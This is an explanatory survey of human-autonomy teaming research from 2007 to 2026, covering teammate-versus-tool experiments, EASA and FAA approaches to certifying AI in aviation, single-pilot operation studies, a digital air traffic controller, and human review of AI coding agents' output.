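The pandemic delayed the main simulation of shared fleets. By Shively's talk in July 2021, the laboratory had run a substitute, but he had no results to present. NASA has since built the Human-Autonomy Teaming Task Battery, which Aerospace America describes as software for studying how operators perform as they take on more uncrewed aircraft.

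## Teammate or tool: experiments and objections, 2007–2026

NASA researchers gave flight-planning software some features of a teammate. Pilots and dispatchers liked it, but the trials did not show that it led to better diversions. A fair test of teaming would compare a machine designed as a teammate with an equally capable one designed as a good tool, but hardly anyone has run that test. Even *Teammates Instead of Tools* varied how much the software did, not whether it behaved like a teammate. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that compared human-autonomy teams with all-human teams, or changed only what people believed about the machine.

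### What robots lacked

In 2007 Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass, who studied people's responses to technology at Stanford, challenged the assumption that robots would succeed as teammates. Drawing on research on human teams, they argued that robots lacked humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so people might find them untrustworthy and reject them. The following year, Groom wrote in *What's the Best Role for a Robot?* that members of a successful team share a goal and a mental model, put the group's needs before their own, see their dependence on each other as a good thing, know and fulfil their roles, and trust one another.

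Groom thought all of this depended on conversation. If one rescuer reports that a room is "clear", another has to work out whether that means free of people or free of fire, and check that they agree. Robots at the time could respond to some words and gestures but could not clarify meaning in this way, so people could never be certain that a robot shared their goal. Robots also lacked ordinary human motives. A rescuer tries to survive, protect colleagues and finish the job all at once, whereas a robot might drive into a fire and stay there, and Groom expected its human partners to feel betrayed when it did.

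Some of these requirements are hard to apply to machines. A robot with no needs of its own always puts the group first, but only if the requirement is about behaviour rather than motives. Groom accepted that a robot might convincingly fake a mental model, and she did not rule out robot teammates. But she questioned whether building them was the best goal for the field, because the requirements were so hard to meet. Robots already filled simpler roles, such as vacuuming a floor or letting a rescuer see inside a collapsed building, although she thought these roles did not use robots' full potential.

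Calling a robot a tool does not stop people from treating it socially. Groom cites a study in which half the families with a Roomba vacuum cleaner developed a social relationship with it, naming it and talking to it.

Software has since become much better at conversation, which weakens Groom's main argument. *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* (2023) raises an objection that better conversation doesn't answer: a machine has nothing to lose if the work goes wrong, and this imbalance of vulnerability generally undermines trust between partners. But test pilots came to trust the F-16's automatic ground avoidance because it rarely gave false alarms, even though it had nothing to lose either. Perhaps people need shared vulnerability to regard a machine as a colleague, but not to rely on it for a particular job.

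### A computer model joins a drone crew

Nancy Cooke's research group in Arizona tested an artificial teammate, a computer model that flew a simulated drone with two human crew members (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, 2016). The Air Force Research Laboratory built it with ACT-R, software that imitates human memory, vision and learning. The model had about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words, and it communicated with the crew by text chat.

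In missions of 40 minutes, the crew had to photograph a series of targets. The work went best in a fixed order:

- The navigator told the pilot about the next target and any limits on speed and altitude.
- The pilot and the photographer agreed on a speed and altitude that suited the camera.
- The photographer told the others whether the picture was good, so that the aircraft could move on.

The model flew well in solo tests, in which simple programs stood in for its crewmates. It scored 889 over 120 runs, while human pilots in one of the group's experiments averaged 767. The programs were probably easier partners than people, who mistype and ask odd questions. Cooke and colleagues predicted that the model would do worse in a team, because they expected it to offer and request information at the wrong moments, give its crewmates little back-up and fail to adapt to differences between them.

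*Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) compared crews with three kinds of pilot: the computer model, an inexperienced human, and an experimenter acting as an experienced pilot. There were ten crews of each kind. Over whole missions, crews with the model performed about as well as crews with an inexperienced human, but they dealt with each target less efficiently. Crews with the experienced pilot generally did best.

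With only ten crews of each kind, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the model and the inexperienced pilots. Still, the model gave its crews no clear advantage, even though it had outscored human pilots when working alone. The experienced pilot's crews showed how much a pilot could contribute by knowing when to ask for information and when to supply it.

Cooke's group analysed the messages and found that crews with the model volunteered and requested less information than all-human crews. The model seldom sent information unless asked, and the human members adapted in an unhelpful way, volunteering less themselves over time.

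This mattered most when something unexpected happened. During missions the experimenters introduced "roadblocks", such as a new target or a broken communication channel, and checked whether the crew members who needed to act did so in time. According to *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, human-autonomy teams scored lower on this coordinated awareness, and the synthetic agent failed to anticipate what its teammates needed. For example, if the navigator learns of a new target, the photographer needs to know early enough to change the camera settings. An experienced pilot would pass the news on, but a pilot that waits to be asked may leave the photographer unprepared.

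These experiments show that a machine can perform well individually without being a good crew member. A more capable machine might not have the same trouble, because the model's behavior came from rules that programmers wrote more than a decade ago.

Such a model takes years to build, so Cooke's group also ran experiments in which a hidden person played the machine. Cooke argued in a keynote talk that this method lets the needs of teams guide the development of autonomy, instead of the other way round. Its weakness is that the hidden person may be better at teamwork than any machine engineers can build.

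### What the word "teammate" changes

Some experiments change only what people believe about their partner. In *The Impact of Perceived Autonomous Agents on Dynamic Team Behaviors*, Demir, McNeese and Cooke gave every crew a human pilot but told some that the pilot was synthetic and others that it was a person in another place. Crews that believed they had a human pilot did better, which suggests that some of the difficulty in human-autonomy teams comes from people's expectations. But *From testbeds to high-stakes work* describes another experiment in which people who thought their teammates were artificial viewed them more positively and coordinated better.

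It is easy to make people feel part of a team with a computer. In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) told some of their 56 participants that they and a computer depended on each other for their results. These participants saw the computer as a teammate, thought its information was better and conformed to it more. Sharing a team identity with the computer, without this dependence, had no such effect.

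Conforming more to a computer's advice helps only when the advice is right. A captain who sees the diversion computer as a partner might accept its recommendation of a blocked runway more readily than one who sees it as a calculator. Feeling part of a team could therefore increase automation bias.

James Walliser and colleagues published two experiments in 2019 that come closest to a direct test of teammate against tool. In the first, participants worked with a human or a software agent, either collaborating with their partner as a teammate or directing it as a tool. Those in the teammate condition had more positive feelings and, as *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* reports, sent more messages about the task, but they did not perform better. In the second experiment, participants set goals and clarified roles with their partner before they started, and this improved performance.

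HAT's recommendations include goal setting and clear roles, so the second result favours teaming in practice. But operators could also agree on goals and roles for a very good tool, just as surgeons plan how they will use an instrument without regarding it as a colleague.

More recent evidence on training is similar. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* reports that people whose training presented AI as a teammate performed better in the long term and were more satisfied than those whose training presented it as a tool. The review attributes this to the coordination strategies and realistic expectations people gained from the teammate training. It also describes evidence that practising teamwork only with other people may not transfer to working with AI, because people then expect an AI system to behave like a human colleague. Crews may gain most of the benefit by learning what a particular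 machine can and cannot do, whether the training calls it a teammate or a tool.

### Two reviews in 2022

O'Neill and colleagues reviewed 76 studies to learn what made human-autonomy teams work better or worse. Reliable agents and agents that explained themselves generally helped. Teams that included a machine tended to communicate less than all-human teams and often performed worse. Most of the experiments used simulated tasks, and many used students as participants. O'Neill and colleagues thought some findings were clear and consistent, but they called for research on how a team's make-up affects its results.

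Comparing human-machine teams with all-human teams can show whether a machine is as good a colleague as a person. But an airline may be choosing between two computers, one designed as a teammate and the other as a tool, and this comparison doesn't show which is better.

The National Academies report of the same year came from a committee led by Mica Endsley, whose experiments with Kiris had shown that people are slow to take over from automation. The committee saw value in designing people and AI systems as a team, but held that people should be in charge, for ethical and practical reasons.

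The committee also found large gaps in the evidence. It expected operators to monitor highly capable AI poorly, and warned that transparency helps only once something has drawn the operator's attention to the machine. Plays, the named plans that operators call, had reduced workload even when the play did not fit the situation well. But nobody had yet combined plays with deep-learning AI, and their effect on operators' situation awareness needed more research. Designers also lacked methods for working out in detail how people and machines should interact.

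### Shneiderman's alternative

Ben Shneiderman thinks "teammate" is a bad metaphor for a machine. In his 2020 article and later work, he argues that it encourages designers to imitate human voices, faces and personalities instead of exploiting what computers do better than people, such as searching huge databases, reading sensors that detect what people cannot, and displaying a great deal of information at once. The metaphor can also mislead users about a machine's abilities and blur who is responsible. A human colleague can take the blame for a mistake, but responsibility for a computer's mistake lies with the people who designed, bought or operated it. The Federal Aviation Administration has since also warned against treating AI as a person.

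His alternative combines high automation with high human control. The examples in the table are his.

| | Low human control | High human control |
|---|---|---|
| **High automation** | Airbag, pacemaker | Digital camera, lift |
| **Low automation** | Music box, mousetrap | Bicycle, piano |

A digital camera sets the focus and exposure and corrects for a shaking hand, while the photographer chooses the subject, sees a preview and decides when to press the button. Neither the automation nor the photographer's control reduces the other. Shneiderman also discusses hospital pumps that let patients decide when to take a dose of pain relief but limit how much they can take in a given time.

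The camera is an easy case because the photographer can see the result at once and take another picture, but a captain cannot preview a landing at an airport 100 miles away. The photographer also has only one camera, while someone who follows 30 flights cannot closely control them all. Even with control and automation on separate axes, a designer still has to decide which choices go to the operator and what happens if the operator does not respond.

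Shneiderman's claim that the metaphor misleads designers is also hard to test. He can point to humanlike robots that failed, but designers may have built them for reasons other than the metaphor. Researchers could get stronger evidence by giving two groups of engineers the same problem, describing the machine as a teammate to one group and as a tool to the other, and comparing the results.

Much of what NASA built and called teaming would suit him well, because the ground station's table and sliders would be just as useful in software that nobody called a teammate.

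### The case for keeping the metaphor

Defenders of teaming reply that people will respond socially to capable machines whether or not designers want them to. *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* argues that if researchers ignore the social side, machines will remain tools and people will lose some of what the partnership could offer. The review also criticizes engineers for calling any group of people and robots a team, even when the members do not depend on one another, and argues that words such as "trust" lose much of their meaning when engineers apply them to machines.

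A stronger reply is that some machines have to act when nobody can direct them. If a drone loses its radio link while searching for a missing hiker, the operator cannot adjust its route. Unlike a camera, the drone must then model what its operator would want and continue accordingly, while the operator has to predict where it will go. Because of situations like this, Lyons and colleagues make intent and a shared mental model part of their definition of a team.

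Shneiderman could answer that the operator should set limits beforehand, such as a search area and a time to return. NASA's working agreements set limits this way. The two sides would then build much the same drone but describe it differently. They would still disagree about how much the drone should infer when the limits don't cover the situation. A drone that guesses may find the hiker, or it may fly somewhere the operator would have forbidden.

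### When the combination does worse

A more basic question about teaming is whether a person and a machine together do better than either alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, that each measured people alone, the AI system alone and the two together. For the meta-analysis, they expressed the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a small correction for sample size.

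| Comparison | Average g |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The same, in tasks that create something | +0.19 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the two together did worse than the better of the two alone. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, an AI system detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and the two together with 69%. In another, people identified birds in pictures with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they reached 90%.

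Decision tasks, such as classifying images or making forecasts, showed losses. Tasks such as writing text or producing images had significantly better results, but their average gain was not clearly different from zero, and they accounted for only about a tenth of all results.

The pattern makes sense if people have to judge when to overrule the machine. Take a decision with two possible answers, and let a be the share of cases the machine gets right. The person catches a share c of its mistakes and wrongly overrules a share w of its correct answers. The person improves the result only if

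c × (1 − a) > w × a

Suppose the machine is right in 90 of 100 cases, and the person catches 60% of its mistakes and wrongly overrules 5% of its correct answers. The person fixes 6 cases and spoils 4.5, so the combination is slightly better than the machine alone. If engineers improve the machine until it is right in 98 cases, the same person fixes 1.2 and spoils 4.9. A veto that helped with the weaker machine now does harm. (These figures are invented.)

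This result is awkward for HAT because it means that leaving a person the power to decide can lower average performance. Transparency does not obviously solve the problem. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments that gave people explanations or the AI's confidence and those that did not.

But most of these experiments did not study teams in the HAT sense. Typically, a person received a recommendation and made a single decision. The AI system had no role of its own, neither side could ask the other a question, and the division of work did not change. By O'Neill and colleagues' standard, a system that only recommends does not qualify as an autonomous agent. The meta-analysis gives strong reason not to add a human reviewer to a machine that outperforms the reviewer and call the result a team, but it can't show how well people and AI systems would perform if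 they depended more on each other.

Its benchmark also suits some jobs better than others. An airline cannot choose the machine alone if the machine cannot land the aircraft safely in every emergency. Average accuracy is a poor guide to rare failures outside the conditions the designers planned for, which are the main reason for keeping a pilot. The case for a human decision is strongest where the person knows something that the machine does not. In the invented diversion, for example, a captain who has heard about the blocked runway can catch the computer's mistake almost every time without overriding its good recommendations.

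### Autonomy and ownership of work in 2026

By 2026 researchers had begun to test arrangements in which people and machines did different parts of a job. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* reviews 104 studies published from 2015 to 2025. Aviation and defence account for 12% of them, and games and entertainment for 19%. Only eight studies had autonomy as their main subject, and the review did not grade the quality of the studies, so its conclusions about autonomy rest on a small and uneven body of evidence.

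In some of these studies, people and AI did better together than either did alone. In one, a driving simulation, a program passed control between the person and the AI only when safety rules were about to be broken, which avoided the instability of frequent or random switching. In another, a system assigned tasks according to skill. These results give some support to the third HAT claim, about changing the division of work, but in both cases a program made the assignments, and the person did not need to negotiate with a teammate.

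Professionals in one study wanted a machine's autonomy to depend on signals such as legal or ethical stakes and the machine's confidence in its answer. They worried that they would stop noticing failures if the machine worked on something too different from their own task. This worry resembles the out-of-the-loop problem, but the study recorded what they expected and did not test what they would do.

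An AI system's predictability can matter more than its ability. The review describes experiments in which an update made an AI system more accurate but made its team perform worse, because users had learned when the old version was likely to fail and could not tell when the new one would. In a cooperative card game, people preferred a partner that followed fixed rules to one that had learned to play, although their scores were about the same. A tool can also be predictable, so these findings support good design more than they support treating AI as a teammate.

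The evidence on ownership of work (people's sense that a job and its results are theirs) points towards keeping the machine subordinate. In one study, designers who used AI early in creative projects treated its suggestions as material to judge, and stressed that the process was still their own. In another, people became less willing to adopt an AI system and more worried about their jobs as it took over more responsibility. Being able to override the system, seeing it work well or hearing a colleague recommend it could soften this reaction.

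A simulation of hospital triage in a pandemic came closest to linking ownership with real control. Teams felt more engaged and more in control when the AI advised them, or when they chose which cases to give it, than when it made all the decisions. With full automation, they also felt less moral pressure. The review interprets this as disengagement from the ethical stakes rather than relief from a heavy workload. Such disengagement resembles the abandoned responsibility on Sheridan's list, and it is a problem even if the AI decides well, because a hospital would still expect its staff to answer for these decisions.

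## Regulators and air traffic trials, 2023–2026

Aviation authorities approve a system before it flies, so they have to decide early how much control people should have over an AI system's decisions. A hospital, by contrast, can hold its staff responsible for such decisions without checking how much control they had. Since 2023, regulators in Europe and the United States have published plans for approving AI in aviation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has made "human-AI teaming" an official category, while the US Federal Aviation Administration warns against treating a machine as a colleague.

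### EASA's classes of AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and drafts safety rules for the EU. It promised a "human-centric approach to AI in aviation" in its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023). In a concept paper that puts the roadmap into practice, EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority they have.

| Class | Division of authority |
|---|---|
| 1A: augmentation | The person decides and acts, with support from the AI system |
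| 1B: cognitive assistance | The system helps the person choose, but the person decides and acts |
| 2A: cooperation | The system decides or acts within a fixed division of work, and the person can override it |
| 2B: collaboration | The same, but person and system share a goal and can change the division as they go |
| 3A: safeguarded automation | The system decides and acts while a person monitors it remotely |
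| 3B: unsupervised automation | The system decides and acts with nobody supervising it |

In the invented diversion, a class 1B computer recommends an airport and the captain enters the route. A class 2A computer has the standing task of handling diversions, so it turns the aircraft and reports what it is doing. With a class 2B computer, the captain can mention the blocked runway, get a new plan and agree on who will arrange it with air traffic control. EASA expects collaboration to include shared situation awareness and good communication, neither of which is essential for cooperation. (It adds that a machine has only a "situation representation", and uses the other term for ease of reading.)

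The captain has the same authority in 2A and 2B. These classes differ in whether the division of work can change, which is the subject of the third HAT claim.

Level 2 includes levels 5 to 7 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, so the computer could wait for approval, allow twenty seconds for a veto, or turn the aircraft first and inform the captain afterwards. EASA holds the user accountable in all three cases, although the captain's power to decide is very different in each. EASA's definition of explainability partly addresses this by calling for understandable information at a suitable time, but a captain could get a clear explanation and still have too few seconds to act on it.

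EASA also plans to keep AI out of the most critical functions at first. Engineers give each part of an aircraft system an assurance level, from A if its failure could be catastrophic to D if the effects would be minor. EASA will initially reject machine learning at levels A and B, and will accept systems that learn from unlabelled data only at level D.

EASA's limit works only if the criticality ratings are right. A manufacturer that overestimates what the operator can do, as Boeing did with MCAS, could rate an AI system as less critical than it is, and the limit would then not exclude the system.

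### The proposed European rules

The concept paper is guidance, but EASA has begun to turn it into rules. It published its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA wrote in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

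The trade site Unmanned Airspace reports that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, including human factors and ethics, and had a three-month comment period. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would write this general framework into the rules for particular areas of aviation. The blog 120magl reports that the draft excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that continue to learn in service. These exclusions would be consistent with the cautious approach in the concept paper.

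Level 3 is further from becoming law. In 2026 EASA proposed a third issue of the concept paper, which explores operations where the human is remote or absent, and invited comments until 12 August. In the previous issue, EASA had said that Level 3 would require it to reconsider who is accountable. Accountability is a harder problem at Level 3 than at Level 2, where EASA could leave it with the user, as it is now.

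### The FAA and the word "copilot"

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* takes a different approach to teaming. The Air Current reported that the agency released it at a meeting of specialists in July 2024, more than four years after EASA's first roadmap. One of its seven principles is "Avoid Personification", under which AI can perform the functions of an autopilot but cannot be a copilot or take part in crew resource management, the teamwork training from which NASA had derived its principles for teaming.

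The FAA gives two reasons for not talking about AI as a person. Doing so can obscure who is responsible for safety, since a machine can't be accountable for anything. It can also lead pilots to expect the software to make the mistakes a human colleague would make, when its modes and malfunctions are different. The FAA wants pilots to understand that they cannot reason or negotiate with the software.

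A manufacturer that wanted both agencies to approve the diversion computer would have to classify it for EASA and, at Level 2, meet objectives written for human-AI teaming. The FAA starts from its existing rules. It treats problems between pilots and automation as ordinary human-factors problems unless AI adds a new risk, and it requires the designer to specify which responsibilities belong to people and which requirements the system must meet.

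The agencies also describe responsibility differently. EASA holds the user accountable throughout Level 2, whereas the FAA holds that responsibility shifts to the designer when automation takes over a person's task. If the computer chose the blocked runway, someone following EASA's paper would first ask whether the captain should have overridden it, while someone following the FAA's would ask whether the computer had met its requirements. In practice, investigators would ask both questions, and neither document decides who is legally liable.

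The two agencies therefore differ less in practice than their dispute over words suggests. Both want to start with less critical uses, and the FAA would not necessarily reject a system that EASA calls a collaborator. The words may matter more in training. In one experiment, people conformed more to a computer's advice when they saw it as a teammate, which gives the FAA's concern some support, although the experiment did not involve flying.

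Neither approach guarantees that the responsible person has real control. In the World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions* (2026), Eding Yi points out that someone can be formally responsible without having the time, information or technical means to influence the outcome. Yi proposes that regulators specify which decisions a machine may make alone, which need human confirmation, and which it may make in an emergency, with people reviewing them later. The F-16's automatic pull-up would belong in the last group.

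### One pilot awake at the controls

EASA had to consider operator agency in more detail when manufacturers asked about leaving one pilot alone in the cockpit. They proposed extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), a more modest change than the single-pilot flights NASA had studied. Both pilots would be at the controls for take-off and landing, but one would sleep during part of the cruise, so airlines could carry fewer pilots on long flights. European rules already allow a pilot to nap for up to 45 minutes, but an eMCO rest period would last two hours or more.

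EASA commissioned a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre to carry out a study with a budget of €930,000, according to EASA's *Extended Minimum Crew Operations and Single Pilot Operations Safety Risk Assessment Framework*. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) brings together the study's literature reviews, interviews with manufacturers, large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. One experiment used an Airbus A320 simulator to examine fatigue, boredom and the effects of waking up, and the other used an A350 simulator to examine normal flying and failures.

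In the A320 experiment, pilots flying alone rated their workload at or below a comfortable, busy pace, and they reported being bored throughout. Yet 80% of the crews reported high fatigue, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. These results are consistent with the HAT claim about too little control, but the pilots may have been tired because they had no company or because the session was long, rather than because they had too little to decide.

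A sleeping pilot is not monitoring the flight and may take a while to recover after waking. Earlier research found that sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can last up to 35 minutes. The A320 experiment found no effect of sleep inertia on performance, and crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a rest period. But few crews took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started. Crews also said it was difficult to work as a team again after an interrupted rest.

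In the A350 experiment, the procedure required the returning pilot to wait until the grogginess had passed. Most participants had difficulty following this rule and considered it especially unrealistic if the returning pilot was the captain. Some emergencies would also leave no time to wait. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people can typically act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds, and in that time the sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the danger and put on an oxygen mask.

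In an older simulation that Rutten and colleagues cite, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. The researchers found no single instrument that could detect every kind of incapacity. Cameras can track drooping eyelids, but sunglasses and changing light may interfere, and pilots are unlikely to accept intrusive sensors. A fellow pilot, however, can notice odd behaviour and ask about it.

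Another option is for cabin crew to check on the pilot every 15 minutes. If the pilot is equally likely to collapse at any moment between checks, and the next check always reveals it, the average delay is 7.5 minutes, five times as long as in the older simulation. Cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

In the A350 experiment, one pilot dealing with a medical emergency chose the wrong diversion airport. The crew corrected the mistake only after the resting pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. This single case cannot establish how often lone pilots make such errors, but it shows what a second pilot can contribute even when the first is awake, qualified and in full control. Software could check some predictable tasks, but Rutten and colleagues found no technology or procedure that could fully replace a second pilot's check.

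The researchers concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate that extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) were as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls. This is a weaker claim than saying eMCO is dangerous. EASA says the experiments on normal flying and failures were meant to find possible problems, not to measure how likely they were. Manufacturers had also withheld details of some of the systems they were developing to help a lone pilot, so the researchers could not judge how well these would work. But the manufacturers want to remove an existing safeguard, so it is reasonable to expect them to provide the evidence.

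### What EASA decided, and how others responded

In response, EASA turned its rulemaking towards new cockpit technology for flights with two pilots, including systems that reduce workload or monitor pilots' alertness. This "Smart Cockpit" could later make other kinds of operation possible, but only if data from normal flights show that the technology improves safety. *EASA suspends research on single-pilot operations* (Dharma, 2025) described the decision as a suspension of research. EASA itself says that further research and better technology must come first, which leaves the idea open.

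Two-pilot flights are a sensible way to test an incapacity detector, because engineers can compare its alarms with what the other pilot noticed. But these flights cannot show how a pilot behaves after two hours alone, so EASA would still need separate tests before allowing eMCO.

Manufacturers argue that cockpits are already automated enough for one pilot to manage long stretches of cruise, and that new equipment and procedures can make up for the second pilot's absence. They told the researchers that eMCO aircraft would have pilot monitoring systems. Under their concept, the autopilot would stay on throughout, and the lone pilot would call the other back if the work became too demanding.

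Pilots' unions reject the idea. The European Cockpit Association objects to removing highly qualified safety professionals from the cockpit and warns that putting economic gains first tends to harm safety. According to Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, the international pilots' federation IFALPA said that science now supported pilots' concerns, but conceded that the study was "not a final verdict". ALPA, the North American union, reprinted *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025), which argues that doctors would need a new way to assess medical risk because current practice relies on a second pilot.

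Both sides have a financial interest. Manufacturers could sell aircraft that need fewer pilots, and unions want to protect their members' jobs. The study supports the unions' position on current technology but not a permanent ban, since a future system might detect illness and check decisions as well as a colleague does.

### A digital air traffic controller

Böhm, Meier and colleagues report in *Design and positioning of an HMI for cooperative working* that Europe is short of about 700 air traffic controllers and that air traffic control causes more than half of current delays. An executive controller and a planner normally share responsibility for a sector of airspace. One person can do both jobs at quiet times, and the German Aerospace Center (DLR) wants to make this possible in heavier traffic.

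*Empowering Human-AI Collaboration in Air Traffic Control through Smart Interaction Design* (Tyburzy, Jameel and colleagues, 2024) presents DIRC, a digital controller that gives instructions to aircraft itself, as part of DLR's plan to let one person handle a sector's traffic. Before developing DIRC, DLR gave a single controller more assistance tools. In simulations, this controller handled up to 80% of the sector's declared capacity, the maximum traffic specified for it, but having so many new tools added work.

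DIRC takes the flights it can handle, and the human takes the rest while overseeing DIRC's flights. This resembles the "leftover" principle, although the human can intervene. In one version, DIRC guides all aircraft above flight level 365, or about 36,500 feet. It contacts the human if it cannot solve a problem or is guiding an aircraft below that level. Controllers and other experts who tried a prototype liked the clear boundary, but some thought it would complicate emergencies. The controllers did not expect DIRC to manage complex situations and preferred to manage those themselves.

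A fixed boundary would put DIRC closer to EASA's class 2A, but DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026) also describes the partners dynamically coordinating which tasks each will take, which is closer to 2B. It reports that human and digital controllers together managed up to 25% more traffic than the sector's current maximum. According to DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control*, European controllers took part and handled this traffic safely and efficiently.

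"Up to 25%" means that 25% was the best result, not the average. DLR's announcements don't give the number of controllers or describe the traffic situations, and they report no test in which DIRC failed and a human had to take over.

Such a test matters because the more traffic DIRC lets a controller handle, the harder it would be for the controller to take over if it failed. Suppose a sector's declared capacity is 40 aircraft an hour. A single controller with assistance tools could handle 32 at DLR's earlier figure of 80%, and a controller with DIRC could handle 50. If DIRC failed at the busiest time, the controller would face 18 more aircraft an hour than the tools alone would allow, and would know less about many of them because DIRC had been guiding them. Böhm and colleagues recognise that a backup system must be able to step in automatically after a malfunction.

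Their own experiment suggests another difficulty, which is that dealing with a digital partner may distract controllers from the rest of the traffic. Four controllers and six other experts looked at a still image of traffic, turned to an interface to resolve a request from the digital controller, and then looked back at an image in which something had changed. They noticed 67% of the changes with one design and 63% with the other, and took about 14 seconds on average to find them. But real traffic moves continuously, and the experiment had no comparison in which participants dealt with a human colleague.

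### An AI pilot that waits for authorisation

Some developers keep the human in charge by making the machine wait for approval. CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* describes a 2026 test flight over Rhode Island in a small Cessna Caravan flown by software from Merlin Labs. The software received instructions from a mock air traffic controller and answered by radio in a computerised voice. When the test pilot said "Authorize", the aircraft began turning to a new course. Later the software flew the approach to touchdown.

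Merlin says it has completed hundreds of test flights and is working towards FAA certification. It also has a contract worth more than $100 million to bring its technology to the US Air Force's C-130 cargo planes. Its chief executive, Matthew George, argues that human error still causes 80% of aviation accidents. That figure does not count the accidents that pilots prevent, so it does not measure how many lives replacing pilots with machines would save. George says that Merlin wants to put AI alongside pilots and that pilotless passenger flights are still far away.

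Waiting for authorisation corresponds to level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The pilot can veto a turn before the aircraft makes it, but has to know what the controller said to use that veto well. If the software mistakes a heading of 240 degrees for 340, a pilot who has stopped listening to the radio may authorise the wrong turn. The demonstration CNN saw cannot show how often that would happen. Because complacency takes time to develop, a useful test would include a misheard instruction late in a long, uneventful flight.

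## Software agents and the people who supervise them, 2025–2026

Many programmers now spend all day reviewing and authorising what a machine proposes, as Merlin's test pilot did over Rhode Island. The machine is an AI agent, software built on an AI model that can take actions such as running code, searching the web or sending messages. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions agents took through its public interface. Programming is therefore a good place to test claims that came from aviation, although differences between the two kinds of work limit the comparison.

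### Five roles for the user

Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels describe who makes a given decision. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank agents by the user's role over a whole job. In their example, a person asks an agent to help them understand how generative AI has affected the US economy.

| User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
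| Operator | Suggests searches, summarises reports and completes code on request | Plans the work and makes the decisions |
| Collaborator | Drafts a plan and works on its share of the tasks | Edits the plan, divides the tasks and takes over any of them |
| Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice and preferences | Comments, pauses the agent and requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
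| Approver | Works alone until it is blocked or reaches a consequential action | Supplies passwords and accepts or rejects proposals |
| Observer | Does everything, including working around obstacles | Reads the logs and can shut the agent down |

The collaborator's role is closest to human-autonomy teaming, since both sides plan, communicate often and can hand tasks to each other.

Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy as how far its designers intend it to work without its user, regardless of how capable it is. An agent that must consult the user before every action has little autonomy, even if it is very capable, and a simple agent can have a lot if its job is narrow. On this view, designers who adopt a better model need not change the user's role from collaborator to approver.

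However, the scale doesn't account for how many actions an approver signs off, which may be three a day or three hundred. Feng and colleagues warn that disengaged users may start to rubber-stamp requests. Rubber-stamping matters when organisations use the scale to judge risk, as *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) proposes for agents they build for themselves. An approver who has stopped reading the requests is in practice an observer, so a risk rating based on the approver's official role could be too low.

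### Twice as many changes to review

The claim about too much control is easiest to test in code review. A programmer submits proposed changes to a shared program as a pull request, and a colleague normally checks them before they are added. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 for engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed within twelve months. The study used the company's internal records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, but the company took no part in the analysis.

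The average active developer's output more than doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. It is less certain how much of the increase AI caused, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them. The main estimate by He and colleagues is that AI use raised a developer's output by a factor of about 1.5.

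Total pull requests grew even faster, to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level. Pull requests per reviewer therefore roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
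| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Because the total tripled, these percentages understate the change. For every 100 pull requests before the target, there were about 310 at the end. The number that no person reviewed would have risen from 11 to about 99, and the number that received written comments from 39 to about 65. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and handled most of the extra load by approving roughly twice as many without comment.

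He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, even though reviewers clearly had less attention for each change and the second HAT claim predicts that overloaded operators will miss things. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures are crude because they don't capture service failures, undiscovered defects or code that will be hard to maintain.

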